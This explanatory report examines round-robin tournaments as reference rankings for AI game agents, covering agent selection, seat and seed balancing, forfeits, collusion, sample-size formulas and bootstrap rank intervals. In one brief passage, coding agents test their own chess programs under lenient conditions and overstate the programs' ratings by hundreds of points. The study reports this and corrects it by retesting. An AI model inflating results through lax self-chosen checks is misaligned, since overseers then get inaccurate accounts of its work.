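# Round-robin tournaments as ground truth for ranking AI agents by strength

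## What a round-robin ranking is and why it is used as ground truth

In a round-robin tournament, every entrant plays every other entrant, normally the same number of times. Football leagues and many contests between computer programs use this format. The *Snakes AI Competition 2020 and 2021 Report* (2021) describes a contest in which programs play the video game Snake against each other. Each pair met three times in 2020 and thirty times in 2021, and the organisers ranked the programs by number of wins, breaking ties by number of draws. *Ranking Mechanisms in Games* (Volz and Naujoks, 2018) lists how the competitions at that year's Computational Intelligence and Games conference ranked their entries. Four used round robins, including the StarCraft and Hearthstone competitions.

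Contests like these use a round-robin to pick a winner. Some researchers also treat a round-robin's final order as the correct ranking of the programs by strength, and they judge other rankings against it.

An agent is a program that chooses moves or actions. In this report, each agent is a fixed version that does not learn between games. The agents in a tournament form its pool, and all the games between one pair of agents make up a match. A pool of n agents produces n(n − 1)/2 matches, which is 15 for six agents and 45 for ten. The win matrix records how many games each agent won against every other agent and how many they drew. An agent's total score is its number of wins in the tournament, plus half a point per draw unless the organisers set another rule. Sorting by total score ranks the agents from strongest to weakest.

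Researchers have to infer an agent's strength from its results because inspecting the agent, such as the weights of a neural network, doesn't reveal how well it plays. Mathematicians have worked out the result of perfect play for some games, but that doesn't show which of two imperfect players is better. A single game between them is also weak evidence, since the weaker player sometimes wins.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on opinions to compare language models, the AI systems that produce text. Researchers often compare these models by collecting votes from people or verdicts from another model. According to the paper, both kinds of judge are subjective, apply inconsistent standards and have biases such as favoring long answers. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw regardless of what anyone thinks of the play. The researchers therefore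 built a platform on which models play chess, poker and Werewolf (a game of hidden roles), with every pair meeting under identical conditions. The poker tournament alone had ten models and 20,000 hands for each of the 45 pairs, or 900,000 hands in all.

### Two uses for a reference ranking

A reference ranking is an order of agents that researchers take from a tournament and treat as correct. They can use it to test evaluators, which are people, AI judges or procedures that rank the same agents, usually from much less evidence than the tournament provides. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (2022), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues gave ten people up to two hours to watch six agents play, with charts of how the agents scored their possible moves. They then compared each person's ranking with the tournament's, and two of the ten got it exactly right. The researchers wanted to measure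 how fine a difference between agents an explanation lets people see. A full ranking is a more informative test of this than a choice between two agents, because someone who guesses will pick the better of two agents half the time but has only a 1 in 720 chance of ordering six correctly.

Researchers also use reference rankings to test tournaments with fewer matches. The number of matches in a complete round robin grows roughly with the square of the pool, so it soon becomes expensive, especially when every move requires a paid call to a large language model. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that requests fewer further matches for a pair once the results make clear which of the two is stronger. Across the paper's eight two-player games, it saved 61.9% of the matches that a fixed schedule would have required. Such a saving is useful only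 if it preserves the order of the agents, which has to be checked against a ranking produced without the shortcut. The paper cites a line of research, called active evaluation, that compares scheduling methods by how far their rankings differ from a ground-truth ranking.

*ArenaRL* (2026) uses a variant of the same idea, in which the contestants are several attempts by one AI model at the same open-ended task. An automated evaluation compares the attempts two at a time, and each attempt's score is the share of the other attempts that it beats. Running every comparison takes too much computation during training, so *ArenaRL* tries formats with fewer comparisons and keeps the full round robin as the "gold standard" for judging them. Despite the shared vocabulary, this is a weaker standard than a chess tournament, because each result is itself a judgment by the automated evaluation, and playing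 every pair doesn't remove a bias that runs through all of those judgments.

### Six agents and 15,000 games

The tournament that Dodge and colleagues ran is small enough to show in full, and it is the running example from here on. The game is similar to noughts and crosses, but players take turns placing a piece on any free square of a 9 by 4 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022), the dissertation that grew out of this and related studies, cites a proof that the first player can force a win on this board, but none of the six agents plays nearly that well.

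All six agents descend from one neural network, which takes the board as input and estimates, for each of the 36 squares, the chances of winning, losing and drawing after a move there. The agent scores each square as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, rules out occupied squares, and then picks one at random, heavily favouring the best scores. Dodge explains that without this randomness, every game between the same two agents would play out the same way.

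The researchers trained the network by having it play 125,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. For each available move at each position, the program played ten random games to the end and used the proportions of wins, losses and draws as the values for the network to learn. The resulting base agent beat the random opponent 98.2% of the time, but it defends poorly. Dodge attributes this to the training method, since the opponent in a random playout will probably miss the winning square and the values therefore understate how dangerous a threat is.

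The other five agents are "mutants", a name borrowed from software testing, where engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them. The recipe is short:

1. Copy the base network.
2. Pick one of its layers.
3. Add random noise to the weights in that layer, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10.
4. Save the result as a new agent.

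The researchers made 24 mutants, one for each combination of six layers and four noise levels, and chose five that were spread evenly in quality. Agents #2 and #3 have noise of 0.1, in layers 2 and 3 respectively. Agents #4, #5 and #6 have noise of 1, in layers 5, 4 and 1 respectively.

Dodge had also tried other ways of making weaker agents with an earlier network. Saving copies at different stages of training and training against different opponents both worked fairly well. Making an agent misread certain squares gave erratic results. Adding noise gave the most control and needed no new training, but Dodge and colleagues admit that it may resemble only random errors, not the systematic ones that real machine-learning systems make.

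The makers knew exactly how they had altered each agent, but they still had to play the games to find out how those changes affected the ranking. Three of the mutants have the same amount of noise and differ only in where the noise is. In the trials on the earlier network, noise near the output did the most damage, yet the weakest agent in the final pool has its noise in layer 1, presumably the layer nearest the input.

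Each pair played 1,000 games. Each row of the matrix below shows how many games that agent won against the agent in each column.

| Agent | vs #1 | vs #2 | vs #3 | vs #4 | vs #5 | vs #6 | Total wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 (base) | – | 726 | 837 | 967 | 965 | 975 | 4,470 | 530 | 0 |
| #2 | 274 | – | 668 | 940 | 965 | 964 | 3,811 | 1,189 | 0 |
| #3 | 163 | 332 | – | 526 | 913 | 778 | 2,712 | 2,288 | 0 |
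| #4 | 33 | 60 | 474 | – | 592 | 858 | 2,017 | 2,982 | 1 |
| #5 | 35 | 35 | 87 | 408 | – | 909 | 1,474 | 3,514 | 12 |
| #6 | 25 | 36 | 222 | 141 | 79 | – | 503 | 4,484 | 13 |

The conference paper's table omits the match between #5 and #6, so its figures here are inferred from the totals. Agent #5 won 1,474 games, of which 35 + 35 + 87 + 408 = 565 were against the four agents above it, leaving 909 wins against #6. The same subtraction gives 79 losses and 12 draws, and the three numbers add up to the expected 1,000. Dodge's dissertation includes the missing cell, with the same figures. The only other draw in the tournament was between #4 and #6.

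The agents are ranked by total wins: 4,470, 3,811, 2,712, 2,017, 1,474 and 503. They are numbered in this order, although #5 did better than #4 against a random opponent. Counting each draw as half a point would raise #4 to 2,017.5, #5 to 1,480 and #6 to 509.5, without changing the ranking. Dodge and colleagues give the gap between adjacent agents as about 700 wins, but the gaps range from 543 (between #4 and #5) to 1,099 (between #2 and #3).

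The head-to-head results, meaning the results of each match taken alone, agree with the ranking. Every agent won its match against every agent ranked below it, most narrowly when #3 beat #4 by 526 games to 474. But the lower-ranked agent still won 2,404 of the 15,000 individual games, about one in six, and even #6 beat #1 in 25 games. Because of these wins, called upsets, a single game is weak evidence of which agent is stronger.

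### What "ground truth" claims here

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that researchers treat as correct when they score something else. Dodge and colleagues put the label "Ground truth" on their tournament table. The claim behind it can be stated exactly. Let p(i, j) be the share of games that agent i would win against agent j if their match went on for ever, and d(i, j) the share that would end in a draw. The long-run score of agent i in a pool of n agents is then

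s(i) = [sum over all opponents j of p(i, j) + ½ d(i, j)] / (n − 1).

The reference ranking estimates the order of these scores. The tournament results give estimated scores of about 0.89, 0.76, 0.54, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 for the six agents.

The individual results are as objective as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say, but the score also depends on the choice of opponents, and a different set can give a different order. In the matrix, agent #3 beat #4 in their own match and finished 695 wins ahead of it overall, but #4 did better against #6, with 858 wins to #3's 778. If only #3, #4 and #6 had entered, the same results would have given #3 526 + 778 = 1,304 wins and #4 474 + 858 = 1,332, so #4 would have come first even though neither agent had changed. That margin of 28 wins could easily be luck, but the gap of 80 against #6 is too large for that, and a pool with more agents like #6 would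 favour #4 more clearly.

The rules of the games also affect the ranking. In the chess games on Game Arena, a model receives the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and it loses if it fails four times in a row to produce a legal move. A high rank therefore reflects the ability to keep track of the board as well as the ability to find good moves. Adding a list of legal moves to the prompt would somewhat change what the games test, and might change the ranking.

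A round robin also doesn't compare the agents with anything outside the pool. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess programs, ran a round robin of 23 programs, with two games per pair, and used it as a check on internal consistency. To place the programs on a wider rating scale, the study had to fix one of them at a rating obtained separately. Without such an anchor, the top agent in a pool may still be a poor player, as #1 is by the standard of perfect play.

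The ground truth in the running example describes long-run results against these five opponents under these rules. Participants in the study had the broader task of ranking the agents from "best" to "worst". Dodge and colleagues still scored them against the tournament order, and called an agent's place in it the "true rank".

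## Choosing the agents and setting up the games

The organiser of a round robin makes several decisions before the first game, and a bad decision can produce a ranking that looks clear but measures something other than strength.

### Where the agents come from

A researcher who needs agents of different strengths can damage copies of one network, as in the running example. This gives close control over the gaps in strength but limits how the ranking can be used. Dodge and colleagues introduce their study with people who must choose among competing systems, such as a car buyer who may have to take a second or third choice because the first is too expensive. Cars from rival makers differ in design, but the six agents all share the same design. Someone who ranks them correctly can spot damage but may still be poor at comparing designs.

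Training checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved at intervals while it trains, have more natural faults and need no extra training. But agents trained against one another may learn mainly to beat one another. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game that involves a lot of luck. Agents that had practised partly against fixed outside opponents were the hardest for outsiders to beat, but in a playoff among 20 trained agents they finished 17.7th on average. A tournament with only trained agents would have made that training method look poor.

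Competition entries bring more variety, since different authors try different methods and all of them want to win. But the organiser can't choose how far apart the entries are in strength, and may receive several that are nearly equal. In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), AI agents built on language models wrote programs to play board and card games, including Gomoku, in which players try to get five in a row on a 15 by 15 board. In the first Gomoku round, the two best of six entrants averaged 0.88 and 0.85 points a game. The two worst, whose programs moved more or less at random, averaged 0.25 and 0.23.

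Many people want to see commercial language models ranked, but companies update and withdraw them. A model also needs a harness to play, which is the software that describes the game to it and reads its reply. When Plomecka and colleagues re-entered eight models on Game Arena with an updated harness, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64%. The 15 unchanged entries each moved by at most 27 points. The agent in such a tournament is therefore the model together with its harness, and the organiser has to keep both fixed. Even then, two models can play under one name. Fu and colleagues substituted the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet when tool errors stopped Claude Sonnet 4 from producing any code three times in a row.

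### How far apart the agents should be

If the agents are far apart in strength, every evaluator ranks them correctly, so the test doesn't separate good evaluators from mediocre ones. If they are very close, evaluators do little better than guessing, and the reference ranking may itself be wrong.

The gap in total wins is only a rough guide to how hard two agents are to tell apart. In the running example, #5 finished 971 wins ahead of #6, and #3 finished 695 ahead of #4. But #5 won 909 of its 1,000 games against #6, while #3 won only 526 against #4. An evaluator who watches a single game between #5 and #6 will therefore usually see the better agent win, while a single game between #3 and #4 is close to a coin toss. The difficulty also depends on which games the evaluator sees, as well as on the pool. The same evaluator would find #3 and #4 much easier to separate by watching them play the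 two strongest agents, against whom #3 won 495 games out of 2,000 and #4 won 93.

Pools of commercial models tend to include many of similar strength. Plomecka and colleagues ranked 39 models over ten games, and their results clearly separate 693 of the 741 pairs but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. A researcher testing evaluators on these models would do better to pick six or eight with clear gaps in strength than to use all 39.

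One way to get suitable gaps in strength between agents is to run a short pilot tournament with more candidates than needed and keep a well-spaced subset. The final ranking should then come from new games. The selected agents' pilot results may be partly due to luck, so reusing those games would make the gaps look wider or more even than they are.

### Counting the games

The total number of games is the n(n − 1)/2 pairs times the games per pair.

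| Agents | Pairs | Games at 40 per pair | Games at 1,000 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 600 | 15,000 |
| 22 | 231 | 9,240 | 231,000 |
| 39 | 741 | 29,640 | 741,000 |

Dodge and colleagues could play 1,000 games per pair because small networks choose moves quickly and with little compute. Games between language models are more expensive. Game Arena caps chess at 40 games per pair, and Plomecka and colleagues report costs that work out to about $8 a game. At that rate, a full chess round robin of 39 models would cost roughly $240,000 with 40 games per pair and $6 million with 1,000.

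A new agent has to play every agent already in the pool, so a fortieth model would add 39 matches. An agent that leaves early can miss its matches against newcomers. Game Arena retired six models in early October 2026, before they had played all the newer ones, so 30 of the 741 chess pairs never played. Across all ten games, 293 of 6,972 matches were missing. If an agent misses matches against strong newcomers, its win rate will overstate its strength. Simply adding up wins no longer works, so the organiser can either drop the retired agent or estimate its strength with a statistical model that accounts for who played whom.

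It also helps to play in complete rounds, in which every pair meets once from each side before any pair meets again. If the money runs out or a machine fails halfway through, the organiser still has a balanced win matrix.

### Seats and seeds

In many games, one seat has an advantage. Dark Hex is a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board without seeing the opponent's stones. Plomecka and colleagues cite data from Kaggle, the competition site that hosts Game Arena, in which the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. The sampling error is about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the advantage. The advantage is probably larger between equal players, because the data include mismatches that the stronger model would win from either seat.

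Suppose an organiser writes a program that goes through the pairs in order (1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and so on) and always lets the agent named first start. Six identical agents play 1,000 games per pair, and whoever starts wins 61.6% of the time. Agent 1 starts in all five of its matches, so its expected total is 5 × 616 = 3,080 wins. Agent 2 starts in four, so its expected total is 4 × 616 + 384 = 2,848. The expected totals keep falling by 232 per agent, to 1,920 for agent 6. The table would show six evenly spaced agents, each of which had beaten everyone below it, although they differ only in their place on the list. Playing more games would make this false order look more certain.

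To offset any advantage from moving first or second, each agent starts half the games in every match. This matters more in some games than in others. Plomecka and colleagues list a small advantage for White in chess and none for either side in draughts, while in Four in a Row the first player can always win with perfect play. In Dots and Boxes, which player benefits depends on the size of the board.

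Games with cards, dice or random starting positions add luck that alternating who starts doesn't remove. The organiser can have the agents play each game twice, swapping seats but reusing the random seed, the number from which the program generates the deal or starting position. Each agent then gets the stronger hand or position once. Fu and colleagues did this for bridge, replaying each deal with the sides exchanged. On Game Arena, the scheduler requests the missing game of a swapped pair even when it would otherwise stop matching those two models.

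Sharing seeds makes the results more precise as well as fairer. When Plomecka and colleagues took the shared seeds into account, the uncertainty interval around the difference between two models was about 10% narrower in poker and 12% narrower in a bargaining game. To get the same precision from unpaired games, they would have needed about 23% more games in poker and 28% more in the bargaining game.

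Exact swaps are impractical when many agents sit at one table. For Texas Hold'em with up to 12 players, Fu and colleagues shuffled the seats after each of 100 rounds and relied on seat advantages averaging out. An organiser can check any seating method by counting how often each agent sat in each seat and how often it won from there.

### Getting different games

Two agents that always choose the same move in the same position have only two different games to play, one for each starter, and they repeat those two however long the match is. Leaving draws aside, a match of 1,000 games can then end only 1,000–0, 500–500 or 0–1,000. These scores look decisive, and they will count as overwhelming evidence in a statistical formula that assumes 1,000 independent games. The organiser can detect the repetition by counting the distinct sequences of moves in the match.

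One solution is to add randomness to the agents' own choices, as in the running example. But an agent that sometimes picks its second-best move plays a little worse than it could, so the ranking applies to this weakened version.

Chess programmers usually prefer an opening book, a list of starting positions reached after a few standard moves. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* used a fixed book of 20 positions when it retested its chess programs. If two fully deterministic programs play each position twice, swapping colours, they can produce at most 40 different games, and any further games would be repeats. Programs that search until a clock runs out are rarely fully deterministic, since a busy computer may cut the search short. StarCraft organisers get variety by using several maps.

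New starting conditions can change what the tournament measures. In the chess part of *CATArena*, the programs written by Claude Sonnet 4 came first under the standard rules with an average of 0.90, against 0.58 for those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under altered rules, which included shuffled starting positions, Gemini's programs came first with 0.90 and Claude's fell to 0.65. This is an extreme case, because the models wrote new programs for the altered game. An organiser should choose openings or maps that resemble the conditions the ranking is meant to cover, and should give every pair the same set.

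### Crashes, time-outs and illegal moves

Some games end because an agent fails to make a valid move, and an early win of this kind is almost no evidence of how well the winner plays chess. ChessBenchLLM, a public log of 6,151 chess games between language models, includes three games between Qwen3-235B and MiMo-V2-Flash on 30 March 2026 in which White forfeited on move 1 for illegal moves. On the same day, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, beat MiMo-V2-Flash twice by forfeit, once in two moves and once in three.

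Whether to count a forfeit as a loss depends on what the ranking is for. A loss is fair if someone plans to run the agent unattended, because they care whether it crashes. Counting forfeits needs more care in a study of whether people can judge the quality of play. Participants who watch only completed games can't see that an agent finished last because it crashed, so they will lose marks for ranking it by its moves.

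A program that never works has little effect on how the other agents rank. In *CATArena*, the chess program written by DeepSeek's model depended on the chess engine Stockfish, which the model had failed to set up. The program scored zero, and repeated rewriting didn't fix it. Every rival collected the same free points, so their order didn't change. An agent that crashes only occasionally distorts the ranking more, because some opponents get more free wins than others. For instance, an agent that crashes only in long games gives extra free wins to defensive opponents.

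Organisers can screen out broken entries before the tournament. In a student contest at Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, every program first had to win a best-of-three match against a random player. According to *Results of the AI1 Kalah Tournament*, the program moved first from a position known to be winning, and the organisers disqualified any program that failed to win.

Another option is to prevent the error. Ananda Kumar gave language models a list of the allowed moves and replaced any illegal choice instead of ending the game. One of the models, Gemma, made only 21 illegal choices in 135,319 moves, so the replacements can hardly have affected the result. With a model that often fails, however, many of the moves would come from the replacement rule instead of the model. Games that fail through the organiser's fault, such as a lost connection to a model, should be replayed.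 The safest course is to record forfeits separately from ordinary wins, work out the ranking with and without them, and report any change in the order.

These rules include time limits. In the study of programming languages, the coding agents had chosen their own conditions for testing their chess programs. They played few games with very short time limits and overestimated the programs' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points. The study therefore retested every program with two minutes per game plus one second per move and the same rules for ending games early. A different time limit might change the ranking, since some programs gain more than others from extra time.

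### Agents that change during the tournament

Using a win matrix assumes that each agent stays the same from the first game to the last. Some competitions deliberately let agents change. In the StarCraft competition at the AIIDE conference, a bot can save files about its opponents and read them in later rounds. The organisers release the files only after a full round, so every opponent in a given round faces a bot with the same amount of experience. Without that rule, agents that met a learning bot early would have an easier match than those that met it late.

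Even with the rule, the total score combines results from several versions of the bot. A bot that tries out openings for twenty rounds and then wins consistently may finish with the same score as one that was mediocre throughout. Its final rank also depends on the length of the tournament. Plotting each agent's win rate round by round will usually show whether its strength changed during the tournament.

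*CATArena* goes further because it sets out to measure learning. In the first of four rounds, each language-model agent receives the game's code and a sample player, and writes its own program. After the programs have played each other, every agent gets its rivals' code and the records of all the games, then rewrites its program for the next round. Saving every version keeps the rankings interpretable. For two-player games, all the versions from all the rounds then play each other in one round robin, so six agents with four versions each make a pool of 24 fixed programs and 276 pairs.

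Fu and colleagues measure learning as the average of G(n) − G(1) over rounds 2 to 4, where G(n) is the average score of an agent's round-n program against all the other programs in the pool. Most agents showed no steady improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's programs gained 0.17 at bridge and 0.12 at Texas Hold'em but lost 0.45 at Gomoku and 0.17 at chess. After seeing the first-round code for Hold'em, two agents copied Claude's strategy. Such copying brings agents closer in strength, so a ranking from the last round may rest on much smaller differences than one from the first.

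People can also adjust agents between games. Stephenson, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Ludii as a Competition Platform*, proposed a league lasting several months in which teams might alter their agents between games to fix faults or prepare for the next opponent. That could make a good contest, but its table would rank development teams rather than agents. To produce a reference ranking of agents, the organiser has to freeze each version and treat any change as a new entry.

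### When rank is the prize

Unlike mutants, people who enter a competition have a stake in the outcome. Caspar Oesterheld discusses the consequences in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. His main example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Typically, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the game famous by running round-robin tournaments between submitted programs.

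Oesterheld imagines occasionally giving a player the chance to make the opponent lose 100 points, without being detected or losing any points itself. A player that wants a high rank, rather than just a high score, has a reason to do this, because the opponent may drop below it in the table. It would even give up a few of its own points to do so. The incentive is strongest in small pools, where any given opponent is likely to be a close rival. Oesterheld guesses that it matters little in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points, and that it matters more in complex games.

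In games that end only in a win, a loss or a draw, this kind of spite is impossible within a match, because an agent can hurt its opponent only by improving its own result. Agents can still collude, since one can lose to another on purpose.

The best-known case of collusion comes from a prisoner's dilemma tournament held in 2004 to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that opened with a prearranged sequence of moves so that they could recognise one another. After two of them had matched, one kept cooperating while the other defected and collected the maximum score. They defected against outsiders, which held down the scores of rival entries. Southampton's programs took the first three places, and many of their helpers finished near the bottom. The ranking was correct under the rules, but the top programs would have done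 far worse without the helpers.

To prevent spite, Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants at random into groups A and B. Every program in A plays every program in B, and the organiser ranks each group separately. Nobody gains rank by hurting an opponent, because no program competes for rank with the programs it plays. With 40 entrants, each would face about 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes the scores less reliable. Outsiders could also restore the incentive for spite by merging the two lists or running their own round robin on the published programs. Publishing ranks without scores would make the lists harder to merge, but would hide how close the leading entries were.

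A more basic drawback of the split for a reference ranking is that it produces two orders with no comparison between them. Six agents would give two lists of three, which rank only 6 of the 15 pairs.

It would not have stopped the Southampton team either. Helpers in group B could still have fed points to their partners in group A, and the Southampton programs in A would have helped their teammates in B by defecting against outsiders there. Limiting entries per author is more useful against teams, as is searching the win matrix for agents that do very well against a few opponents and poorly against everyone else.

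## How many games each pair needs

Even in a fair match, the weaker agent can finish ahead by luck. More games make this less likely, and the organiser can use basic statistics to calculate how many are needed after deciding how small a difference in strength the tournament should detect.

### The margin of error in one match

Suppose agent A beats agent B with probability p in every game, no game affects another, and there are no draws. Score each game 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses. The average score is p, and its variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent games add up, so A's wins over n games have variance np(1 − p). Dividing the wins by n to get a win rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, a typical distance between the observed win rate and the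 true one:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

In a long match, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

In the running example, #3 beat #4 by 526 games to 474. The standard error of #3's win rate is √(0.526 × 0.474/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 49.5% to 55.7%. The interval includes 50%, so 1,000 games aren't enough to establish which of the two is more likely to win. Two equal agents would produce a gap at least this wide in about one out of ten 1,000-game matches.

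The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. It is largest when the agents are evenly matched. Ananda Kumar gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for 200-game matches between trained agents and language models, in which the trained agents won nearly nine games in ten. For an even match of the same length, the margin would be about 7 points.

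The formula fails for a clean sweep, because a score of 40–0 gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. *SWE-DUEL* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament in which coding agents hide bugs for one another to repair. One agent repaired all 13 of a rival's bugs, but the Wilson interval for its failure rate still runs from 0% to 22.8%.

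Draws make a score more precise. Haworth's *Self-Play* (2003) shows that the variance per game is s(1 − s) − d/4, where s is an agent's average score, counting a draw as half a point, and d is the share of draws. The paper reanalyses matches of 3,000 games in which the chess program Fritz played a copy of itself that searched one move less deeply. In the deepest match, the version that searched deeper won 1,059 games, drew 1,592 and lost 349. Taking the draws into account cuts the margin of error on its score from about 1.7 percentage points to 1.2.

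### Games needed to tell two agents apart

To plan a match, an organiser needs to choose how often it should give a clear answer. The usual choice is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that equal agents would produce a "clear" winner only 5% of the time, while a real difference of the chosen size would show up 80% of the time. The number of games is then

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

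The first term in the brackets sets how far from 50% a result must be to count as clear. The second adds enough margin for 80% of results to reach that threshold. When p is close to 50%, the formula simplifies to about 2/(p − 0.5)², so halving the edge quadruples the number of games needed to detect it.

The table applies this to neighbours in the running example, treating each observed score as the true one. For #5 against #6, a draw counts as half a win.

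| Match | Observed score | 95% interval | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 v #2 | 72.6% | 69.8–75.4% | about 36 |
| #2 v #3 | 66.8% | 63.9–69.7% | about 67 |
| #3 v #4 | 52.6% | 49.5–55.7% | about 2,900 |
| #4 v #5 | 59.2% | 56.2–62.2% | about 230 |
| #5 v #6 | 91.5% | 89.8–93.2% | about 9 |

The approximation is rough for very short matches, so 9 games should be read as "a dozen or so". The figure of 2,900 is uncertain because #3's true win rate is unknown. The match would need nearly 20,000 games if that rate is 51%, but only about 600 if it is 55.7%. Deciding in advance what edge is worth detecting therefore makes more sense than working backwards from a close result.

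The stronger agent can also win a match by too small a margin to be clear evidence that it is stronger. If #3's true rate is 52.6%, it would finish ahead in about 95% of 1,000-game matches, but fewer than 40% of those matches would pass the 5% test.

### A secure total and an unsettled match

The order of #3 and #4 by total score is settled, even though the match between them is not. Agent #3 leads by 695 wins, of which only 52 come from that match and 643 come from its better results against the other four agents.

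As Haworth notes, the variance of the difference between two independent results is the sum of their variances. #3's games against the other four agents contribute about 610 to the variance of the lead, and #4's contribute about 452. Each game between #3 and #4 moves the lead by two, because a win for one is a loss for the other, so their match contributes four times its ordinary variance of 249, or about 997. The total is about 2,059, and its square root gives a standard error of 45 wins. The lead is therefore 15 standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 606 to 784.

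By the same calculation, about 34 games per pair would give an 80% chance of a clear gap between the totals of #3 and #4. The totals of #4 and #5 are the closest and would need about 44. Fifty games per pair, or 750 in all instead of 15,000, would therefore have been enough if the goal was only to rank the agents by total score. Even 15,000 games are too few to determine which agent wins each match-up.

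This works because #3 and #4 get such different results against the rest of the pool. Two agents with similar results against everyone would take far more games to tell apart, however the organiser compared them.

### What a handful of games shows

Upsets made up 16% of all games in the running example, but the rate ranged from 2.5% between #1 and #6 to 47.4% between #3 and #4. If each pair had played only once, the 15 games would have included 2.4 upsets on average. The chance of no upsets, and so of getting every pair in the right order, would have been 5.6%, the product of the stronger agents' 15 win rates (0.726 × 0.837 × 0.967 and so on). Playing best of three would have raised that chance only to about 15%.

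Ranking agents by their totals also requires fewer games. With ten games per pair, the six totals would be in the right order about three-quarters of the time.

Some published tournaments play only a few games per pair. In *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models played five board games. Every pair played each board game three times, for 2,850 games in all. If there are no draws, two equal players who meet three times will finish 3–0 in one match out of four, so a single match is weak evidence of which player is stronger. Each model played 57 games of each type, which still leaves a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points on its win rate. The researchers found many loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and read them as a sign of unstable play. With so few games per pair, chance alone would produce many such loops.

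Forty games per pair is better, but still noisy. In the *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a version of the chess engine Stockfish played 40-game matches against 50 opponents. A few of these opponents were builds of the same engine for different processors, which should be equally strong. Stockfish scored 34% against one build of the engine Caissa and 46% against another. The gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it, but a reader who saw two different names might have taken it for a real difference in strength.

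### Games that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent games. Deterministic agents that keep repeating the same two games break this assumption completely. Milder versions are common.

Suppose a match uses 20 openings, 50 times each. If A happens to understand one opening better than B, it will tend to do well every time that opening comes up. When games come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, then n games carry about as much information as

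n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With 50 games per opening and a correlation of just 0.05, 1,000 games are worth about 290.

The tournament run by Minn and colleagues shows the effect in real data. Each agent wrote at most 15 tasks, and all its opponents faced the same ones. The agents played 1,219 turns on only 134 tasks. The reviewing agent succeeded in 85.1% of those turns, with a reported 95% interval of 81.0% to 88.6%. That interval is almost twice as wide as it would be if the turns were independent, so the 1,219 turns give about as precise an estimate as 340 independent ones would.

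Playing two games from the same opening with colours swapped can also help, as shared seeds do on Game Arena. When an opening favours White, A tends to win one game and lose the other, so the two results are negatively correlated and their combined score varies less. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a testing system that records each pair of games as one result with five possible values, from two losses to two wins. This takes substantially fewer games than scoring each game separately. Laskos (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, measured a 12% drop in variance with an ordinary set of openings and a 9% drop with a set chosen for balance.

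In both cases the remedy is to treat the whole group as one observation. *CodeClash* (2025), in which language models compete in tournaments of 15 successive rounds, warns that the round scores depend on one another. It calculates win rates from whole tournaments.

It is easy to count one game several times by mistake. In Game Arena's team games, two copies of one model play two copies of another, and the scheduler recorded each game as four identical results. Plomecka and colleagues simulated the effect of this error on Word Association, a game of clues and guesses. Among pairs that the scheduler marked as settled, the order was wrong in 1.68% of cases, compared with 0.26% when each game was counted once.

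### Intervals for ranks

A standard error applies to a score, but readers of a league table usually want to know how far an agent's rank might be off. The common method is the bootstrap, which uses the recorded games to imitate rerunning the tournament:

1. For each pair, draw as many games as the match contained, at random from those it actually contained. The same game can come up more than once.
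2. Add up the scores and rank the agents.
3. Repeat this several hundred times or more.
4. For each agent, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

If games come in groups, the organiser draws whole groups. Plomecka and colleagues also draw separately for each seating order, so every imitation tournament has the same balance of seats as the real one.

In the running example, every gap between neighbouring totals is at least 13 standard errors, so almost every imitation tournament would give the same order and each agent's interval would contain a single rank. If the organiser ranked the agents by matches won instead, #3 and #4 would change places in about 5% of the imitations, so both would have an interval of 3 to 4.

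*CoArena* (2026), a proposal for comparing agents that operate computers, gives a made-up example with much less data. Five agents receive 211 votes in total, or about 21 per pair. The leader's rating lies between 1,073 and 1,206, and the runner-up's between 988 and 1,111. Because these ranges overlap, the method ranks the leader "1 to 2" instead of first.

The bootstrap can only measure variation that is present in the recorded games. If every pair played once, each draw returns the same game, so the ranking appears completely certain even though one game per pair justifies very little confidence. According to *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009), in some problems where the rank intervals are very long, the standard bootstrap gets their order of magnitude right but not their exact length. Drawing fewer observations than the original number can help,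 but the analyst then has to choose how many.
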